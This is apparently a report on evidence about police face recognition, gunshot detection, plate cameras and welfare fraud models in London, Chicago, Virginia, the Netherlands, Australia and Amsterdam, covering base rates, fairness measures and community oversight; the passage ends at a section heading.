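Suppose police scan 50,000 people from each of two groups. Eight people in each group are wanted, and the software flags all of them. It also wrongly flags a few others, at a different rate for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct alerts | 8 | 8 |
| False-alert rate | 0.01% | 0.04% |
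| False alerts | 5 | 20 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 8/13, or 62% | 8/28, or 29% |

The software correctly classifies more than 99.9% of the people in each group. But about seven in ten alerts about people in group B identify the wrong person, because so few of the people walking past are wanted.

By June 2026, the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The trial ended with more than half a million faces scanned, one false alert and no arrests, as Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. One false alert in more than half a million scans is a very low error rate, but as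 of June the only alert had been wrong.

Now suppose engineers cut group B's false-alert rate to 0.01%, but police put so many cameras in its neighbourhoods that each member walks past one four times as often as a member of group A. The cameras make 200,000 scans of group B and still produce 20 false alerts. If the extra scans also find four times as many wanted people, 62% of alerts are correct for both groups. The software would pass any test of equal accuracy, but officers would still be four times as likely to stop an innocent member of group B as an innocent member of group A. Residents need to know how often the cameras scan each group, as well as each group's false-alert rate, to judge the burden.

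### Gunshot detection in Chicago

Chicago police located gunfire with a microphone network called ShotSpotter. Software flags a noise that sounds like a shot and works out where it came from, using the time and direction of its arrival at several microphones. A ShotSpotter employee then listens to the recording, and if it sounds like gunfire, police send officers. The city agreed in 2018 to pay $33 million for three years of coverage in 12 police districts.

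*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, examines what officers found when they responded to ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021.

| Outcome | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Police responded | 50,176 |
| Records give an outcome | 41,830 |
| Officers found evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 |
| Officers recorded at least one stop under the alert's number | 1,056 |
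| Officers recovered a gun in such a stop | 152 |

Police found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Both totals include some alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates. Excluding these alerts and those with no recorded outcome would raise the figure to 14% at most.

Each day, police made nearly 100 visits in response to the microphones' alerts and found evidence of a gun crime on about nine. The records don't show how accurate the system was, because they don't distinguish false alerts from real gunfire that left no evidence. Fireworks can set off an alert, but someone who fires into the air and runs away may also leave nothing for officers to find.

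Police recorded a first-degree murder after 242 of the gunfire alerts and an aggravated battery with a handgun after 1,131. The inspector general also cites a study of Washington, DC, which found that residents called 911 after only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. Microphones could therefore bring help to neighbourhoods where people have stopped calling. But neighbours may have reported many of the murders anyway, and the figures don't show how often officers reached a victim only because of an alert.

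Research on crime rates is less encouraging. After St. Louis installed the microphones, police responded to reported gunfire 80% more often and residents made about 30% fewer calls about shots, but researchers found no significant fall in crime due to the system. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

Alerts also changed how some officers treated people unconnected to any particular alert. The inspector general's staff read 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert's number. In ten, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. One man swore at passing officers and made a rude gesture. They saw something heavy in his pocket and patted him down, partly because of the "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby, and found no weapon. Only one of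 the ten stops led to an arrest.

If the system mistook a firework for a gunshot, the alert could count against nearby residents long afterwards. Only districts with microphones would produce many such alerts, so officers would have had one less reason to search the same man in another part of the city.

Residents learned this because an independent office could obtain the records, though a sixth of the alerts had no recorded outcome. The inspector general concluded that the available data did not clearly show that the system was useful to the police. The city had already extended the contract to 2023. Mayor Brandon Johnson announced in February 2024 that Chicago would not renew it, and the city stopped using the system that September. Residents had good reason to doubt that ShotSpotter was worth its cost and the extra stops, but not to assume that most alerts were false.

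### Laboratory tests of London's cameras

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's face-recognition software on footage from real deployments. The software raises an alert when a face's similarity to a watchlist picture passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 pictures on the watchlist, it wrongly matched 0.017% of people, or about one in 6,000, according to the High Court. With 1,000 pictures, it wrongly matched 0.002%, because a shorter list gives each passer-by fewer chances to resemble somebody on it.

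The evidence in Shaun Thompson's case that accuracy did not differ significantly by race came from a witness statement by Lindsey Chiswick, the force's lead on face recognition. Neither side referred the judges to the text of NPL's report.

The test may also have been too small to detect a difference. At a rate of 0.017%, a test on 50,000 people would produce only eight or nine false matches, too few to compare several ethnic groups with confidence. The result depends on the threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* describes the system as balanced at the thresholds the force uses, which are at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. At lower thresholds, NPL found more false matches among Black people, so a force that lowered the threshold to catch more suspects could not rely on the result from higher thresholds.

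### False alerts on London's streets

Records from the street cover many more people than the laboratory test.

| Period | False alerts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| January to 10 September 2024 | One per 33,435 faces, or 2.1% of alerts | 0.60, rising to 0.64 in July |
| 11 September to December 2024 | None among 453 alerts | 0.64 |
| January to 10 October 2025 | 12 | 0.64 |

The local news site SE Londoner reports that the false-alert rate in deployment records fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The first figure may rest on very few alerts, since seven false alerts out of eight would give 87.5%. Still, the system makes far fewer mistakes than it did. These are police counts, though, and police can count an alert as false only if somebody discovers the mistake.

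The ethnic breakdown of the false alerts is more troubling. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the cameras scanned over three million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. How easily chance could produce this imbalance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black.

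| Black people's share of those scanned | Chance that at least eight of ten false alerts concern Black people, if everyone faces the same risk |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

Black people make up well under half of London's population, so this result would be surprising if everyone who passed the cameras had the same risk of a false alert. The force may have used a different test, but the small number of false alerts is not enough by itself to dismiss the imbalance.

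This can happen even if the software is unbiased. False alerts usually involve somebody who resembles a person on the watchlist, so if the list includes many Black Londoners, Black passers-by will have more potential lookalikes. Thompson's lookalike on the list was his brother, an unusually close match. A laboratory test that used a watchlist with a different ethnic mix could miss this effect.

To find out, researchers would need the ethnic make-up of both the watchlists and the people scanned. The second would take some effort to establish because the system, as an important safeguard, immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match.

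### What the London cameras achieve

The Metropolitan Police credits the cameras with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. About a quarter were for violence against women and girls, and police have charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. For residents who think the police protect them too little, this is a substantial benefit. The figures don't show how many of these people the police would have found without the cameras, or how much longer it would have taken.

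The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, gave the High Court an analysis of 130 deployments of facial recognition cameras between September 2024 and May 2025. The cameras scanned 1.7 million people, about 13,000 per deployment. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, more than NPL used in its tests. The cameras correctly identified about nine people on the watchlist per deployment.

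The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is much weaker. Crime in the area fell 10.5% during the Croydon pilot compared with the same months a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. But police made 173 arrests there, one for every 35 minutes the cameras ran, which implies only about 100 hours of use in six months. The cameras could still have had an effect while they were off, since the arrests may have kept some offenders off the streets and others may have stayed away. But many other things in a town centre change within a year, so a better test would compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

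### Where London's police put the cameras

Under the 2024 policy, police can use the cameras in "crime hotspots", areas about 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the local command area. The force divides London into hexagons and scores each one on how many crimes happened there over three years, how much harm they caused and how many days they happened on. Each command area has its own top quarter, so even the safer parts of London have hotspots. But commanders choose among the hotspots, and crime records partly reflect where police look and which residents report crime.

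Martin Utley, an expert for Thompson and Silkie Carlo, estimated that the hotspot rule would allow cameras in 85% of the force's territory, and later revised this to 62%. The judges found these figures unhelpful, partly because other rules also limit where the cameras can go. The figures are also little help in judging whether the cameras burden some groups more than others, which depends on where police put them and how many people from each group walk past.

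Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, claims in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the cameras disproportionately affect Black and brown communities. She also urges readers to oppose the technology, so her report is a campaign document as well as a source of evidence. The court case did not settle whether the cameras have this effect, because Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality. Page observes that their narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

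Within three weeks of Thompson's stop, the force had decided to review its policy, and it later raised the threshold and published new rules. It also paid Thompson to settle his claim about the old policy. Essex Police paused its live cameras altogether after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A pause is better evidence of good faith than a promise to keep matters under review, because the force has to work without the cameras.

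London's police are expanding their use of face recognition faster than evidence about it is being published. They plan to introduce permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest. The force is also trialling face recognition on phones, which lets officers compare a suspect's photograph with a million custody images, according to the same newsletter's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026).

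If the false-match rate kept rising in proportion to the length of the list, NPL's 0.017% for 10,000 pictures would become 1.7% for a million, or about one person in 60. NPL tested street cameras, so its results can't tell Londoners the real rate when officers use phones. That rate could be far lower, because an officer with a phone can take a clearer picture, and the force may use different software or a stricter threshold.

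Londoners therefore have fairly good reason to believe that an alert from the street cameras is usually right, but much less evidence about whether the cameras burden some communities more than others.

### Undisclosed alerts in New Orleans

In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had received live face-recognition alerts for about two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras run by the non-profit Project NOLA. The alerts came through an app and showed where a possible match had appeared. City law allowed police to use face recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes and required them to report its use to the city council.

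The newspaper linked the cameras to dozens of arrests, so they may have helped catch dangerous people. But in most of the cases for which it obtained detailed records, officers had not mentioned face recognition in their reports, and the police had not told the council about any of them. When matches aren't disclosed, defendants can't challenge them and outsiders can't count the errors.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April. Residents who trusted the police to follow the city's rules had misplaced their trust, even if every alert was correct.

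### Wrongful arrests after face searches

Detectives also use face recognition after a crime to search a large photo collection for people who resemble a suspect. In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, recounts that she had never been to North Dakota and could prove she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. By comparison, the ten people London's cameras wrongly flagged in the force's 2025 report spent a combined total of less than half an hour with officers, so an error rate alone is a poor measure of how much harm a system does.

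The software in Lipps's case searched billions of photographs from the internet. In a collection that large, it will often find a lookalike even if the real offender isn't there. A detective who then compares the photograph with the suspect and sees a resemblance has learned little, because the software chose the photograph for that resemblance. Finding out where Lipps had been that day would have been an independent check. The software's manufacturer says that police must corroborate a match, but according to Vagle it is unclear how much they did so before the warrant.

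The West Fargo police acknowledged "a few errors", and their chief said the department had changed its AI policies. They apologised for any effect on the community's trust but not to Lipps for her time in jail. In doing so, they treated the loss of trust as the main harm, when it was a reasonable response to what had happened to her.

Detroit made more specific changes. Police there arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed to audit earlier cases and to stop officers from arresting people solely because of a match or putting them in a photo line-up without other evidence against them. Residents can later check whether the city followed these binding rules and completed the audit, which a general statement that policies have changed would not allow.

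Vagle writes that wrongful arrests involving AI happen with "unnerving frequency" and cites press reports from New York, Orlando and elsewhere. These cases show that human review can fail badly, but not how often. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police made, and some people may never learn that a match led to their arrest. A list of wrongful arrests also leaves out the offenders whom detectives correctly identified.

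### Number-plate cameras in Hampton Roads

Researchers in Hampton Roads, a Virginia region of 1.8 million people that includes Norfolk and Virginia Beach, compared the locations of police number-plate cameras with census data. Ludwig (2026) reports in *In Virginia, Racism and Redlining Are Fueling a Flock Camera Backlash* that about 80% of majority-Black neighbourhoods and under 40% of majority-white ones had at least one camera. After adjusting for population, majority-Black neighbourhoods had four times as many cameras on average.

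If four times as many cameras in an area produce four times as many scans, drivers there face four times as many misreads, even if the error rate is the same everywhere. Police also collect a much fuller record of where those drivers go. That record can cause harm even when every plate is read correctly. Crow's Nest reported in November 2026 that four officers had resigned or faced charges over misuse of such data.

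Ludwig writes that Black residents of Virginia Beach are 7.6 times as likely as white residents to live in an area with a camera. The figure seems to compare areas, not residents. One of the city's two majority-Black census areas has a camera (50%), as do five of its 76 majority-white ones (6.6%), and the ratio of those shares is 7.6. Because the city has only two majority-Black areas, the ratio would double if police put a camera in the second and fall to zero if they removed the cameras from the first.

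The regional comparison is more reliable, but it doesn't explain why police chose those places. Ludwig reports that race and class were the main predictors of camera locations. Police might reply that they put cameras where there is more crime, and the percentages alone don't rule this out. They also don't measure how many stolen cars or missing people the cameras helped to find. But a driver who has done nothing wrong bears the same burden whatever the reason for a camera's location, so police owe residents an explanation even if they chose every site in good faith.

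Some agencies elsewhere in Virginia have responded to objections. In October 2026 the Henrico County police announced they would end their contract for the cameras because residents had raised "legitimate concerns" about Flock Safety, the main supplier. Richmond's mayor said the city would also leave Flock but did not rule out using another company. Changing supplier might address worries about how Flock handles data, but placement would still be unequal if the new cameras went up on the same streets.

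### Immigration agents' phones in Minnesota

In early 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota. The agents used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches several government databases for a match. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), writing as advocates in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that such tools harm Black migrants most. They say agents targeted people by race and collected information about US citizens.

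Some of this follows from the app's purpose: agents scan people to find out who they are, so they will inevitably scan some citizens. Unlike a street camera, which scans everyone who passes, an agent with a phone chooses whom to scan. If agents choose by race, as Gurmu and colleagues claim, even a perfectly accurate app would put most of the burden on the groups agents suspect.

The advocates' argument about accuracy is weaker. They say that face recognition has historically worked less well on darker skin, and link to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. But that study tested whether software could tell men from women, not whether it could match a face to a name. A more relevant 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others,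 while some of the most accurate showed no detectable difference. Mobile Fortify could have a disparity that large or no detectable one.

Minneapolis estimates that the whole campaign led to 4,000 arrests and cost the community and the city government about $700 million. Neither figure shows what the app contributed. To judge the app, residents would need to know how many people agents scanned, how many matches were wrong and what happened to the people concerned, all broken down by racial group. The department is best placed to produce these numbers. A wrong match could get residents detained, and without the numbers they have little reason to rely on the app's accuracy.

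## Case studies of benefits systems and community oversight

Counts of false alerts and camera sites show little about how officials respond when people object. Officials in the Dutch and Australian governments and in the city of Amsterdam all received early warnings. The two governments defended incorrect debt claims for years, while Amsterdam dropped a fraud model it had tested more carefully than most cities do.

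### How the Dutch tax office chose families

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards registered childcare. Under a 2005 law, the tax office paid parents in advance, based on their own estimate of their costs, and checked afterwards. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and be able to prove it. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) traces what went wrong. The Dutch parliament requested the opinion from the Commission, a group of European constitutional experts.

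In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them as residents and collected benefits in their names. Politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax office used a risk model, software that learned from past correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones on dozens of indicators. Officials checked high-scoring applications by hand, usually asked for documents and could withhold payment in the meantime. They did not know why the software had picked an application, according to a tax office statement in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

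Investigators also followed tips about childcare agencies and treated the parents who used them as a group. They distrusted these parents, assuming that 80% were "bad" and 20% "good". In the CAF 11 case, officials unlawfully stopped payments to whole groups of parents and in the end found no fraud. Parviainen and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether officials' distrust of citizens leads them to automate.

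### The part played by nationality

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. It ignored second passports and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Being foreign could not produce a high score by itself, but it raised the chance of a check when other indicators were present. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the finance minister said staff had added the indicator because of what they found in earlier checks. In that decision, the authority fined the minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality.

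Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a discriminatory loop in which the model learned from experience without meaningful human oversight, reproduced existing bias and flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The origin of the nationality indicator fits this account, since past suspicion shaped the software. But when staff retrained the model in 2018, nationality no longer helped to predict wrong applications, so they removed it, apparently without having asked whether using it was fair. A loop may have operated earlier, but by then it was too weak to keep the indicator in the model.

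Tax office staff also discriminated without the model. In 2014 the office received a tip about false charity deductions on the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. It then pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits, including 6,047 applicants for childcare allowance. Its analysts found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The data protection authority could not determine why such a small tip had led to such a broad search.

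The tax office also said it did not use the model to choose which childcare agencies to investigate. "Racist algorithm" is therefore an incomplete description of the scandal. Officials used the software to help decide whom to check, but it did not set the size of the debts.

### Why parents' objections failed

The debts came from what officials called the "all or nothing" approach. Parents who could not prove a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, sometimes about €30,000, and officials could go back five years. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, said in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that failing to justify €10 should not cost anybody €10,000. Families lost their homes, and some couples divorced.

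Parents who wanted an explanation could reach only a call centre, and from 2013 internal instructions apparently told staff not to help them. Formal objections took far too long. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it began requiring repayments to be proportionate.

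Under the courts' reading of the law, even a sympathetic official could not reduce the debt, so a more courteous call centre would not have saved these families. Letting people give their side is of little use to them when their account of the facts can't change the decision.

Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. Parents faced ruin for incomplete paperwork, yet the office kept poor records of its own accusations. The label was unjustified in 94% of cases because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had never told the parents the grounds. Some of these parents may still have made mistakes.

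The office also gave false information to its regulator, the data protection authority. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of the benefits division withdrew these statements in April 2019. The tax office's own chief legal adviser had pointed out serious problems in a 2017 memo, but parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020.

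### What repair followed

The national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families in 2017, but the tax office left parents to apply for it themselves. Parliament passed a broader hardship clause in 2020, and the government later promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. On 15 January 2021 the prime minister apologised and the government resigned. An election was already due two months later, and the same prime minister returned to office.

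The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government, warned that hasty promises of compensation with no legal basis could reduce trust further when the government failed to keep them, according to NL Times' *Council of State concerned compensation scheme for child benefits scandal victims will fail* (2021). Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the tax office was later fined €3.7 million for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled.

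The Council of Europe's press release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) calls the failings serious and systemic but adds that the rule of law did eventually work. That is fair, but the delay matters. The court's new interpretation and the hardship clause are the most valuable repairs because parents can rely on them in the next dispute. Parents cannot enforce an apology, and a fine on a ministry comes out of public money.

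### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme also made people disprove debts. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) examines how risk profiling harms people in nine countries, including these two, but Robodebt's main fault was in simple arithmetic. From 2016, the benefits agency took a person's yearly income from tax records and, if the person didn't supply payslips, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

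Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, so she was assumed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had earned nothing. She therefore appeared to have hidden income. To clear herself, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

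Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging might not be lawful. Some claimants later won at a tribunal, but the Australian department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and other claimants seldom heard of the decisions. The Dutch tax office did appeal and won a precedent in its favour, but in both countries the parents or claimants who objected had to do so alone.

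The Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The prime minister apologised in 2020, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Almost five years passed between the first legal warning and the concession, and the delay harmed claimants.

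### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew about the childcare scandal when they designed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that caseworkers had been choosing whom to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced, and in over half of cases they found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

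The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which meant it could learn the investigators' habits.

The city consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, opposed the experiment. "We distrusted it from the start", said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After several meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that analysing everyone's data was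 disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In response to the Participation Council, the city removed age and some other variables from the model but went ahead with the project, which the council could not stop.

### Four ways to measure the same bias

Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on about 11 months of old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by several standards.

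| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because its flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

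Better engineering cannot generally remove this conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 applications in group A need investigation, and 20 of 100 in group B. A model catches half of these in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In group A, it flags 20 applications correctly and 6 wrongly, so 23% of its flags are mistakes. In group B, it flags 10 correctly and 8 wrongly, so 44% are mistakes. Its flags are much less reliable in group B even though its error rates are the same in both groups.

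People therefore have to choose which inequality matters most, because software can't. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute concludes that fairness tests can measure a gap between groups but can't determine whether it is justified.

### The bias that changed direction

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to past cases that had needed investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. It did the opposite for cases that had not needed investigation. In the reweighted data, a non-Western background was less strongly associated with errors. The correction worked on the old applications, so the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new ones in 2023.

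| Who or what chose the cases | Applicants more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men and non-Dutch nationals, especially non-Western ones |
| Reweighted model, on old applications | Men still; almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

Reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of this kind of problem. A model corrected for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular districts.

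In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The strength of this evidence depends on the error rates and the number of people in each group. If the model wrongly flagged 9% of 800 men and 11% of 800 women, chance could easily explain the gap. If the rates were 18% and 22%, the evidence against chance would be borderline. This uncertainty fits the view of Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

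Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The city could not compare the model's choices with human ones from the same months because the model had replaced the caseworkers' initial selection.

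The model probably flagged so many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A stricter threshold could have fixed that, but it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

### Whether stopping was a failure

De Koning's team wanted about another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the elected city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

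Smart Check failed as software, but Amsterdam's decision to stop is more encouraging evidence about the city. Amsterdam had set a condition in advance, tested whether the model met it, and gave up the project when it could not be sure. An agency determined to keep the software could have called the results inconclusive and carried on. The decision is also more informative because nobody forced the city to make it. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts how a court struck down the law behind SyRI, another Dutch welfare system, in 2020. The state's compliance in that case showed only that it obeyed a court order.

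The city's openness also counts in its favour. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents, Amsterdam complied immediately, although the reporters had fought for over a year for similar material elsewhere. The city also ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The reporters had to trust the city's answers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but an agency with something to hide would probably not have been this open.

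A less flattering explanation for the stop is that Groot Wassink may have been avoiding a scandal, since he said other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot with enormous bias. Cancellations are also not rare. Parviainen and colleagues cite a count of more than 60 systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled.

The city's conduct afterwards is also mixed. It went back to using caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. Councillors passed a motion asking how the welfare department prevents bias and handles discrimination complaints, and the City of Amsterdam answered in a letter. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists fairer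 treatment of groups among its advantages. It omits the bias in the pilot, so a resident who relied on the register would think better of the model than the officials who cancelled it did.

On balance, the stop gives Amsterdammers good reason to trust the city's handling of a risky experiment, but gives applicants much less reason to trust the ordinary process for deciding whether someone will search their bank statements.

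### Oversight that can refuse

The Participation Council could only advise, but since 2016 more than 20 American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require elected councillors to approve surveillance technology before the police use it. One of the best known, in Oakland, California, followed a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a hub that would have combined camera and other surveillance feeds from across the city. After protests, the city council voted in 2014 to confine the hub to the port.

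Oakland then created a Privacy Advisory Commission of residents. Under a 2018 ordinance, the police must bring it an impact report and a draft policy before the council votes. The city banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in early 2021, and residents can check these bans.

Politicians still make the final decision. In late 2025 Oakland's council approved a contract for Flock number-plate cameras against the commission's advice. San Diego's council approved cameras and plate readers on streetlights in 2023 after its privacy board recommended against them. Residents at least knew who had voted for the cameras. An ordinance achieves less if the police ignore it, as New Orleans police did when they failed to report face-recognition alerts to the council.

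In England, West Midlands Police and the region's elected police commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019 to examine the force's data projects. The chief constable does not have to follow the committee's advice, but the committee publishes its minutes. In 2020 it considered a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had found a coding error that had made the model look far more accurate than it was. The committee unanimously refused to support the model in its existing form, and the police never used it. They might have dropped it anyway because of the error, but the committee's published refusal made it harder to revive the model without the public noticing.

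Some First Nations in Canada have gone further and claimed authority over the data itself. In 2012, the Chiefs of Ontario, who represent First Nations in the province, made an agreement with ICES, a research institute that holds Ontario's health records. The agreement covers data that identifies First Nations people, and researchers need approval from a First Nations committee to use it. The committee can stop a project before anybody builds a model, whereas the Participation Council first saw Smart Check two years into its development.

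The agreement concerns health research, not policing. But Indigenous Canadians worried more than Black Canadians that police would reuse their personal data, and control over reuse addresses that worry more directly than a promise of accuracy would.

### What people in Milwaukee asked for

Residents' views about police software often go beyond whether it works. In 2019, Haque, Saxena and colleagues asked 60 people in Milwaukee to try a crime-mapping program and then interviewed them for *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024). The participants were 39 residents without relevant training, 14 people with technical backgrounds and seven police employees.

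The program finds hot spots by spreading each recorded crime into a small hill on the map and adding the hills together. Wider hills merge into fewer, larger hot spots. Residents and technical participants changed settings such as the hills' width, saw the map change, and learned that the hot spots were estimates. None of the police participants changed the settings, even when the researchers urged them to. They mostly used the first map to confirm what they already knew.

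Many residents saw a use for the maps, and one offered to share personal data to keep them current. But they questioned what the police wanted the maps for. Some suspected that officers would use them to write more tickets in poor areas, and one wanted the police to concentrate on violence and harassment. They asked for several things:

- openness about when police use such software, and for what purpose
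- oversight of how officers stop people and write reports, since those records feed the map
- proof of legal authority before an agency takes someone's data, and details of who can see it
- a way to challenge the purpose of a system as well as its results

Technical participants wanted outsiders to question the analysts' choices. Police participants wanted other things, such as district boundaries on the map and information from investigations. One officer pointed out that bias also comes from residents, who sometimes report a "suspicious" man only because he is Black, and that the police must still respond.

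Kersing (2026), a Dutch doctoral thesis, also describes a demand for access to data. Ceylan, a critic of the welfare system, wants citizens to be able to see every file, notification and note that a municipality holds about them. Such access could have helped the Dutch parents who were labelled malicious without being given reasons.

### Whether the people consulted can speak for others

People who join a panel are rarely typical. Forty-nine of Haque and colleagues' 60 participants were 30 or younger, and one city's volunteers can't represent residents elsewhere. De Koning thought the Participation Council had "too much emotion" ever to support Smart Check as a whole. An official could reasonably ask why 15 people should block a project that most benefit recipients might accept.

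This objection is strong if a panel claims to report public opinion, which a random survey measures better, but weaker if the panel's job is to find faults. The Participation Council's argument against using age didn't depend on how many recipients agreed with it. Someone who has had an investigator at her door may notice a harm that a representative sample would miss, because most people have never experienced it. Emotion is also a poor reason to discount her account, since the childcare scandal had given recipients good grounds for fear.

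A veto needs more justification than advice does, because it overrides people who took no part in the decision. Elected councillors or a First Nation's own government can provide some of that justification, but a panel that officials pick for themselves can't.

### When consultation becomes cover

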